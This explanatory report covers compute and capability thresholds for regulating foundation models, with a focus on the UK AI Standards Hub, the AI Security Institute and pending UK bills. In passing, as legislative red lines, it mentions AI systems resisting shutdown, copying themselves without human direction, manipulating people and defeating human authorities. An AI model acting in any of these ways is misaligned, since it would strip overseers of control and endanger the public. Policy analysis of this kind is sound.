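# The UK AI Standards Hub and the use of compute and capability thresholds to classify foundation models in law

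## What does it mean to classify an AI model by a number?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law or official guidance, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra legal duties. A capability threshold uses a level of tested ability instead. The European Union and California have both written compute thresholds into law. The United Kingdom has neither kind in statute, but its AI Standards Hub brings together standards and measurement bodies that could do some of the technical work a threshold would require.

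### Foundation models

Laws of this sort target foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks described to it in ordinary words, although nobody had explicitly trained it for them. A spam filter, by contrast, does only one task. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the online edition from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires such a model to have "significant generality" and be competent at many distinct tasks.

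Such wording is hard to apply to a particular model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted that a huge collection of web text is plainly broad data and a set of weather records plainly is not, but it found no fully satisfying general test and doubted that terms this vague belong in a regulatory definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found no agreed meaning in November 2026 for "frontier AI", the usual name for the most advanced foundation models. Some definitions compare a model with the best existing ones, others add a test of dangerousness, and governments tend to use an amount of computation. A definition by relative ability changes whenever the best models improve, whereas a fixed figure stays the same until lawmakers change it. Lawyers also have less to argue about when deciding whether a model exceeds a number than when deciding whether its training data are "broad".

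### Training, use and the FLOP

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly exposing the model to data, during which the parameters change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

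Inference is the use of a model after training, for example to help plan a trip by drawing on what it learned about geography, transport and food. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the model, while inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer or act. A threshold on training compute excludes inference, even though recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

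The unit in these laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small quantities. A FLOP total counts operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second at one common level of precision. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

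People easily confuse total operations with operations per second, partly because "FLOPS" can mean either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces a European Commission figure of 10^23 as operations per second, while the Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models gives it as a total. A speed of 10^23 operations per second would require about 320 million A100 chips working at once.

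Three training-compute thresholds recur in the law. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, the AI Act imposes heavier duties above 10^25, and California sets its threshold at 10^26.

| Total FLOP | Written out | Multiple of 10^23 | A100 chips needed to reach it in a year at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 1 | about 10 |
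| 10^25 | 10,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 10^26 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10,000 |

Each increase of one in the exponent is a tenfold increase in compute. Chips run well below full speed in practice, so training takes more of them than calculations that assume full speed would indicate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with roughly 10^17 for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP as of July 2024.

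### Why a law needs a line

A threshold is a simple decision rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes it as comparing some quantity with a set value, with more scrutiny for whoever exceeds that value. Many other fields use such rules. US law gives closer supervision to banks with $250 billion or more in assets and limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Thresholds are partly meant to spare those below them, such as small firms, from the added scrutiny. They also make it clear to firms above them that the duty is theirs. If a law instead placed duties on the makers of "dangerous models", every developer could conclude that it applied only to others.

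The other reason, which explains much of the appeal of compute, is timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for the chips. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Some duties must apply earlier. A developer required to guard a powerful model against theft during training, for example, must know during training that the law applies. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), therefore covers anyone who has begun to train a model and "intends to use" enough computation to cross the line. The EU's reasoning is similar. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's abilities better only after its release.

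Classifying models by a number works only if somebody can check the number. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that many companies may conclude a rule does not cover them when they alone decide. Outsiders could in principle check compute, because the companies that rent out chips can see how much their customers use. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves.

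Crossing a threshold has different consequences under different rules. The lightest is notification, where the developer tells an authority that a model exists or is in development. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, mostly worked like this. A threshold can also trigger testing. Heim and Koessler compare this with US environmental law, where the concentration of a contaminant determines whether officials carry out a thorough risk assessment. Or a threshold can place a model in a legal category. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Models in that class are subject to notification, testing and other duties.

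Putting a model in the wrong category is a more serious mistake than requiring a needless notification, because it can oblige a company to manage risks that its model does not pose, rather than just file some unnecessary paperwork. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should lead only to provisional requirements that cost companies little. They would use compute as an initial filter, then use tests of the model itself to decide which safety measures it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and opposes using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

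### Proxies and their errors

The reason for this caution is that training compute is a proxy. Lawmakers use it in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Similarly, a town council that wants to control noisy bars but has no sound meters might require a licence for every bar with more than a hundred seats, because seats are easy to count and bigger bars tend to be louder.

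With AI models, the link between the number and the risk has more steps. Heim and Koessler describe three: more training compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each connection is loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. Ability is one step closer to risk, which is the main argument for capability thresholds, but the harm a capable model does still depends on who uses it and how well society can cope. The EU institutions acknowledge that compute is a rough measure. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission's guidelines describe it as an "imperfect proxy".

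A proxy can misclassify a model in two ways. A false positive is a harmless model that the rule covers. For example, a publisher might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model for translating novels. Even if careful testing found nothing dangerous, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover the model. A false negative is a dangerous model that the rule misses. A small laboratory might use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the genetics of viruses, and the model might turn out to give expert help with making a virus more infectious. It would still fall below the threshold.

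The second case resembles a current dispute. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could and should still place it in the systemic-risk class, because it is among the most capable models of its kind. Skill at protein design would not be enough, because the Commission would have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

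Laws can allow exceptions to their thresholds. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25, and a developer whose model is above that threshold may argue that it should not be classified that way. The Commission also accepts that some models above 10^23 may lack significant generality and that some below it may have it. California's legislature similarly acknowledges in the findings of SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

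A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. A better proxy for danger can reduce both kinds of error at once, which is why much of the debate is about what to measure as well as where to set the threshold.

### Defining, measuring and choosing

Arguments about thresholds often run together three separate tasks: defining a quantity, measuring it, and choosing the value at which legal duties begin.

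The same model can have different compute totals, depending on which operations the definition includes. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation, but that definition does not specify which operations a developer should add up. Recital 111 includes the computation for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, on the grounds that fine-tuning usually adds little and that many firms may fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

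Measuring means finding the number for a particular model once the definition is fixed. *Thomson* (2026), a paper by the developers of a pair of language models, puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well short of the EU's systemic-risk tier. The developers based this figure on measured chip utilisation; the standard assumption of 30% would have given a figure about 2.2 times lower. Both figures fall between the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds, so the choice of method did not affect this model's classification, but a factor of two could decide the legal status of a model close to a threshold. Measurement is harder for outsiders. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report in The Stack from the summer of 2025, says that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and a further 126 that might be.

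Both of these tasks are technical, and measurement institutes and standards bodies do comparable work for many other quantities. Choosing the threshold's value is partly political. Evidence can show roughly how many models a threshold would cover and what those models can do. It cannot settle how many harmless models a country should burden to cover one additional dangerous one, or how much of the cost small companies should bear.

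Proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares plans for international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and their thresholds for requiring licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. Official bodies also change their thresholds. The European Commission raised its figure for general-purpose models tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, between its draft and final guidelines, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick.

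California's legislators made a similar change to SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers above a certain annual revenue. During the bill's passage, they raised that figure from $100 million to $500 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

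## What is the AI Standards Hub, and what authority does it have?

The AI Standards Hub is a British partnership that helps companies, regulators and civil society groups keep track of, use and help write technical standards for AI. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets terms, methods or requirements, and compliance is voluntary unless a law gives the standard force. The Hub itself does not write standards, make law, license models or regulate developers. Any role it could have in setting a threshold depends largely on its partner organisations, which include the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL).

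### Origins

The AI Standards Hub was one of the key outputs of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that the British government launched in September 2021, according to NPL's *Establishment of new AI Standards Hub pilot*. On 12 January 2022 ministers announced a pilot that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead with support from BSI and NPL. The government's press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, presented the Hub as a way to increase Britain's contribution to global standards and boost investment after Britain left the European Union. The release did not mention foundation models or thresholds. The partners opened the Hub on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they designed it before most of the political concern about foundation models arose.

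The pilot ran for six months, until March 2023. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) put the government's seed funding at about £1.3 million, on top of in-kind contributions from the partners. Neither the government nor the partners appear to have published a later budget for the Hub.

### What the Hub does

The AI Standards Hub divides its work into an observatory, community events, training and research. The observatory is a set of searchable online libraries, mainly a database of AI standards that various bodies have published or are still drafting. The database held 346 standards by the end of the pilot. A company could use it to check, for example, whether anyone is writing a standard for testing language models and whether the draft is open for comment.

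The events include a forum for regulators, which grew during the pilot from 21 people to 71, representing 25 regulatory bodies. Regulators had told the partners that they lacked the time and understanding to influence standards. The training deals with similar problems among companies and civil society groups. One interviewee told the evaluators that standards organisations give newcomers a lot of "very boring documents" without any introduction. The Hub's research work produced two reports and 16 blog posts during the pilot.

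The Hub's work can affect a standard only through the people who write it or comment on it. Taylor and colleagues report that during the pilot the Hub encouraged its users to comment on four draft standards, and that users clicked through 793 times to the BSI website hosting the drafts.

### The partners and their separate roles

Each partner also has its own role outside the Hub. The Turing contributes research on AI and its effects on society, and it also coordinated the partnership during the pilot. Florian Ostmann, who led the Turing's work on the Hub, has since moved to the London School of Economics, which announced the move in March 2026 (LSE, 2026). The Turing does not appear to have announced a successor.

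BSI, founded in 1901, is the UK's national standards body. It brings British experts together to agree standards, publishes more than 2,700 a year, and represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and their European counterparts. It also sells assessments, and in October 2026 it launched three for AI, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One of them tests applications built on language models, such as chatbots, for correct answers and toxic output. This assessment covers the finished application, including the customer's own data and safeguards, rather than only the underlying foundation model, so it would not by itself show which legal category the model belongs in. The new schemes also give BSI a commercial interest in demand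 for AI testing.

NPL, the national measurement institute, maintains the UK's primary measurement standards, which are physical references rather than documents. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether the organisations that test, inspect or certify things are competent and impartial. For a shop's scales, for example, NPL maintains the reference for mass, BSI publishes a document on how to test scales, and UKAS assesses the laboratory that does the testing.

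The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026) lists UKAS as a partner alongside the original three, although UKAS was not one during the pilot.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) supports the Hub, gave it strategic direction during the pilot, and also sponsors NPL. The Department for Business and Trade is responsible for the government's relationship with BSI, according to DSIT's *Shaping tomorrow*, the UK's digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030. A minister who wanted NPL to develop a measurement method and BSI to put it through a committee would therefore be dealing with two organisations linked to different departments, one of which, BSI, is largely independent of government.

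### How well the pilot worked

DSIT commissioned Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy, to evaluate the pilot. Taylor and colleagues used a survey of the Hub's users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the partners and DSIT, and the partners' own monitoring reports. They called the pilot "extremely successful".

The survey only weakly supports that verdict. Just 29 people answered it, about 3% of the 869 who had opened accounts. Of the 25 who answered one question, 17 (68%) agreed that the Hub was helping the British AI community to influence standards effectively. Any score from 6 to 10 on a ten-point scale counted as agreement. The evaluators also report that 82.4% of respondents thought the Hub was a good place to collaborate and share knowledge, but they don't say how many answered that question. With no more than 29 respondents, the only fraction that rounds to 82.4% is 14 out of 17,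 so one different answer would have changed the result by about six percentage points.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. DSIT had also funded the Hub and conducted both the survey and the interviews itself, which raises a question about their independence.

The activity counts are more reliable. Users searched the database more than 6,000 times, and regulators attended the forum. But these figures measure interest in standards rather than influence over them. Most interviewees said the Hub was too new for them to judge whether it had affected the adoption of standards. The evaluation identifies no standard whose wording changed because of the Hub's work.

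The partners said that the short pilot and uncertain funding had already made it hard to set long-term goals. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, while DSIT wanted them to take full ownership and find other sources of income. Taylor and colleagues recommended that the partners spend the next six months planning for the following two or three years.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, unlike the Hub, tests advanced models. It is part of DSIT and began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the government renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The Institute is also far bigger than the Hub. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff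 at more than 100. The Hub's seed funding, doubled to cover a full year, would be about 4% of that budget.

The institute is not a regulator. It examines models before release under voluntary agreements, and developers can refuse. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in September 2026 the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also announced plans for stronger protection against AI threats. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation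 on developers.

The institute therefore has the practical experience that a capability threshold would require, but no legal power to classify a model. If its testers found that a model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, they could tell the developer and ministers, but the finding would not change the developer's legal duties.

Some of that experience may reach standards bodies anyway. The institute contributes to emerging international safety standards, and in April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models that July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

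### Work on foundation models

The Hub's most visible work on foundation models was the second day of its first global summit, held in London on 17 and 18 March 2025. The programme, in the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025), was meant to bring the AI safety and standards communities closer together. The AI Security Institute's director, Ollie Ilott, joined a panel on how different organisations could agree on good practice for these models. Other sessions covered models whose weights (trained parameters) are public and the environmental impact of computing. The environmental session came closest to the measurement of compute, but it covered why the field needs standard methods and metrics for reporting carbon emissions and water use, rather than for sorting models by risk.

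No session on the published agenda was about compute or capability thresholds, although two of that day's sessions had no description. The Hub does not appear to have proposed either kind of threshold elsewhere.

A second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, focused on measurement and assurance, which involve checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. Officials from Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States compared their countries' approaches to testing. Luis Aranda, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), said that standards describe what good looks like, but "they don't tell you how to measure good". White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* also quotes David Bell, BSI's standards policy director, as saying that AI "is testing the system like nothing else ever has".

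Aranda's complaint applies to capability thresholds. If a standard required developers to assess whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, but left the choice of test and the scoring to each laboratory, two competent laboratories could follow it and reach different results.

### From measurement research to law

If a UK law covered every model above a certain amount of training compute, developers would need a common way of counting it, since two reasonable methods can give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of two. NPL could begin work on such a method. Its scientists might give several teams the records of one training run, compare their totals, and work out the measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true figure probably lies.

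NPL has the beginnings of a suitable programme. In January 2026 the government announced an NPL-led Centre for AI Measurement, and NPL has since launched it, according to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. The centre is to develop and validate methods for AI assurance. NPL did not mention counting training compute when it announced the centre, so this would be a new task.

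The research would next go to BSI's AI committee, ART/1, where British experts could turn it into a proposal and settle the UK's position on it. During the pilot, the Hub's partners tried to bring new people into the committee's consultations. The Hub could do the same for a compute standard, for instance by making sure that small developers commented as well as the largest firms.

BSI could then take the proposal to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee where national standards bodies jointly write AI standards for ISO and IEC. The UK is one of many members there and might not get the method it proposed. The government nevertheless supports developing AI standards through bodies such as ISO and IEC, according to a written answer by Narayan reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

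This stage also works for AI today. ISO and IEC have published standards on AI terminology, risk management and how organisations manage AI. James Gealy of the non-profit SaferAI, who spoke at the Glasgow summit, is the editor of a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8. It covers benchmarking advanced language models and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because it concerns how to test models, it is more relevant to capability thresholds than to compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model.

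International committees may be poorly suited to settling the newest questions, however. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness and bias in language models as a case study. The interviewees respected the international bodies' processes and record, but thought they struggled with fast-moving technology and questions of value. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should deal with well-established issues and leave leading-edge technical problems to more specialised partners. On that view, a method for counting operations is a better candidate for an international standard than a test for dangerous capabilities, which testers may have to rewrite with each generation of models. There is still disagreement, though, over whether the count should include fine-tuning.

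Finally, Parliament or ministers would refer to the standard in law. The law might require developers to count compute by the published method, and would separately set the total at which duties begin. The UK has not taken this step for foundation models because it has no statutory threshold for a standard to support, and government policy does not clearly point towards one. DSIT's strategy describes digital standards as a flexible alternative to regulation, with the advantage that they are voluntary and can change faster than law. It mentions the Hub as a source of support for people who face barriers to taking part in standards bodies.

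A recent European standard on the cyber security of AI also grew out of British work. It began with a government code of practice rather than research at NPL, and it went through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) rather than ISO and IEC. The Hub's part was to host a consultation session on the draft, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Events* page. ETSI published the standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. DSIT then began encouraging companies to adopt it, and the government planned to update its code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The British code had become a European standard within about two years, but both remained voluntary.

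## What has the UK proposed, and what is the law there now?

No UK statute classifies foundation models by their training compute or test results. In 2024 the government proposed thresholds based on both, but it has never put them into a bill. A backbench MP and several members of the House of Lords have since made their own proposals, which would leave ministers to choose most of the measures.

### The 2023 consultation

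On 29 March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation. It set out principles such as safety, transparency and fairness for existing regulators to apply to AI in their own fields. The government aimed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Foundation models fit this approach badly, because one model can be used in hospitals, banks and recruitment agencies, and no single regulator covers all of them.

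The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), uses a fictional accountancy firm to illustrate the problem. The firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates against an applicant because a foreign company trained the underlying foundation model on biased employment records. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, although it did not build the model and may be unable to correct it.

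The consultation had 33 questions, three of them about foundation models. One was whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing these models. DSIT reported that half of respondents thought compute was an inadequate proxy for deciding which requirements should apply. Some preferred to assess models by their capabilities and applications.

That result is only approximate. DSIT received 409 written responses and removed 50 duplicates and blanks, which left 359. Not everyone answered every question, and DSIT reported its findings as approximate shares of those who answered each one, so "half" does not mean 180 people out of 359. Officials also classified free-text answers by hand, so a result could depend on how they sorted, for example, a comment that compute might help but only alongside testing. The responses were not a sample of expert opinion either,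 because respondents chose to take part and most came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions.

The reported answer also doesn't quite match the question, because someone could agree that compute is a potential tool and still find it an inadequate proxy. Heim and Koessler hold roughly this position. They would use compute as an initial filter before testing the model itself.

About a third of respondents supported measures such as technical standards and assurance for foundation models. Many praised the AI Standards Hub in answering a separate question.

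### Dynamic and compound thresholds

The government published its response in February 2024. It said any future duties would apply to the few developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", which it defined as foundation models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It proposed to identify these models through "dynamic thresholds", which could change quickly as AI advanced.

DSIT suggested basing the initial thresholds on forecasts of models' capabilities, using training compute and capability benchmarking as proxies. The benchmarking would test models in areas where high capability would pose a high risk. DSIT thought that the two proxies together predicted capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being, and that the government might need a range of thresholds rather than one. It did not specify a FLOP total, a test or a pass mark.

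DSIT accepted the criticism of compute and wanted to define the scope of any rules by capabilities wherever possible. It kept proxies because some controls may have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

A new model has no benchmark scores before it is trained either, so a forecast at that stage would presumably have to use the scores of earlier models, for example by plotting them against compute and extending the line. DSIT did not explain how this would work.

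It also left open what a "compound threshold", a rule combining several measures, would look like. The two imaginary models from the discussion of proxies show why this choice matters. One is a harmless translation model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other is a dangerous virus model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume that a good test would find danger only in the virus model.

| Rule | Harmless translation model | Dangerous virus model |
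|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed |
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP and a dangerous test result | Not covered | Missed |
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP or a dangerous test result | Covered | Covered |
| A dangerous test result alone | Not covered | Covered |

If a model must meet both thresholds to be regulated, the translation model is rightly exempt, but so is the virus model, which should be regulated. If meeting either threshold is enough, both models are regulated, although the translation model should be exempt. Using the test alone classifies both correctly, but only after training, and only if somebody tests small models as well as large ones.

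Under the response, the government would legislate only if it doubted that voluntary measures were enough, concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and was confident that new duties would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. The government promised a series of expert discussion papers on the open questions, but it lost a general election five months later.

### The bill that did not arrive

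Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to introduce. To keep this promise, Parliament would need a way to decide which models are the most powerful, and a threshold is an obvious candidate.

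In June 2025 the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale asked when the proposals would come. The minister, Chris Bryant, replied that the government would introduce them as soon as it had them, according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no such bill. In a House of Lords exchange on AI legislation that July, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government's spokesperson pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister but has not revived the original plan.

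### The law now

Parliament has given ministers one new power over AI safety. Rough reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows them to make AI safety regulations, particularly to deal with harms from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the power by October 2026. It is an unlikely basis for a compute threshold because it focuses on illegal content, and the amount of computation behind a model is a poor guide to whether it produces illegal images.

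Existing laws also apply to AI companies. The data protection regulator has taken action against organisations whose AI systems handle personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority considers that competition and consumer law apply to both the developers of foundation models and the businesses that use them. These laws apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. But DSIT concluded in 2024 that many regulators struggle to enforce their rules against the developers of the most capable models.

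Rough's briefing mentions no Act or regulations that set a compute threshold in the UK, and any claim that the UK already has one would need such a law to support it. The 2024 response is the most likely source of confusion because it refers to thresholds, but it is a policy paper and places no duties on anyone.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that such systems could cause human extinction, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

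The bill defines superintelligence by the harm it can do. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign's own draft, describes it as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes an almost identical definition from the bill. Other clauses of the version introduced in Parliament may differ from the draft, which contains some errors, such as a penalty for ignoring safety precautions that cites the wrong subsection.

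A definition based on outcomes does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, and it covers a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it. But it is very hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, and a law that applied only once the answer was known would be too late. ControlAI's draft therefore also regulates what it calls precursors, which include computing resources and certain skills of AI systems. Ministers would set much of the detail through regulations.

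The draft requires ministers to list compute as a precursor resource, but it defines compute as a capacity to perform operations rather than the total number of operations used to train a model. A company with 1,000 chips has the same capacity whether it runs them for a day or a year.

Under the draft, ministers could designate the main suppliers of compute. These suppliers would have to record who uses their compute, how much they use and, where known, why. They would also have to report regularly on any customer using more than a share of their capacity set in regulations. This rule would reveal little about the size of a model. If the share were 10%, a supplier with 1,000 chips would have to report a customer using 150 of them, but a supplier with 100,000 chips would not have to report a customer using 5,000.

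For capabilities, the draft lists four precursor skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to set precautions for developers to take against "material" improvements in these skills. An improvement is material if an expert evaluator would consider it meaningful. Ministers could also specify tests and thresholds, but a result above a threshold would be evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive proof.

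Suppose the regulations treated a ten-point rise on a hacking test as evidence of a material improvement, and a developer's new model scored 15 points higher than its last one. The developer could argue that the test was faulty. If the court still found a material improvement, it would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. To convict the developer of recklessness, the court would also have to find that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

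This differs from an ordinary capability threshold because it depends on how much a model has improved rather than how capable it is. It could also cover much useful work. For example, a security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. On a literal reading, that company would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, which the draft treats as facilitating the development of superintelligence. That offence carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the draft rules out a defence based on intended benefits.

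Figueiredo (2026) reported on 8 September, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government had refused to back the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the bill. The government said it was not the right approach.

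According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was due to have its second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, on 13 November 2026. MPs do not appear to have debated it that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use it to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Bills from MPs outside the government rarely become law, and this one is unlikely to without ministers' support.

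### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Members of the House of Lords have tried to add AI rules to a government bill on protecting the computer networks behind essential services. The bill already covers data centres whose rated load exceeds a threshold in megawatts, which could be mistaken for a compute threshold. Rated load describes the electrical load of a building's computing equipment, so a data centre that stores bank records and never trains an AI model could exceed the threshold.

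UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments up to 26 August 2026, includes one from Lord Clement-Jones that is close to the ideas of 2024. It would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain "frontier AI systems", inspect their developers and order them to suspend a system that does not meet the standards. Ministers would define these systems in regulations by training compute, capabilities or other matters they thought appropriate, so they could choose a compute threshold, a capability threshold, a compound threshold or something else.

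The powers would apply only if a system met the definition and its capabilities posed a material risk to the networks that essential services use. For example, if ministers set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a model above it with no useful hacking ability would count as a frontier system, but the Institute could not order its developer to do anything.

Baroness Kidron proposed a stricter rule that did not use compute. Providers of certain AI services would have to show that their products could not cross "red lines", such as resisting shutdown, copying themselves without human direction or helping terrorists develop biological weapons. The AI Security Institute would have to approve each product before its release in the UK. Showing this would be difficult, because a failed attempt to make a model do something does not prove that it cannot do it. DSIT acknowledged in 2024 that available testing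 methods might not justify declaring any system "safe".

Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would create a rebuttable presumption that organisations following a designated cyber security standard had met the corresponding legal duty. Ministers would have to designate ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard on managing information security. The amendment does not cover the classification of AI models, but a similar provision could give legal effect to a standard for counting compute or testing capabilities.

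Ministers accepted part of the case for new powers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they have opposed a single cyber regulator, which the peers also proposed. It also reports that DSIT, which had supported the AI Standards Hub, no longer exists and that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport now supports the bill. The government has also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models. An amendment from Clement-Jones, Kidron and Baroness Harding would have allowed ministers to order shutdowns in an emergency.

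On 12 October the government announced it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and look at ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It planned to consult industry and add further rules through secondary legislation, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports.

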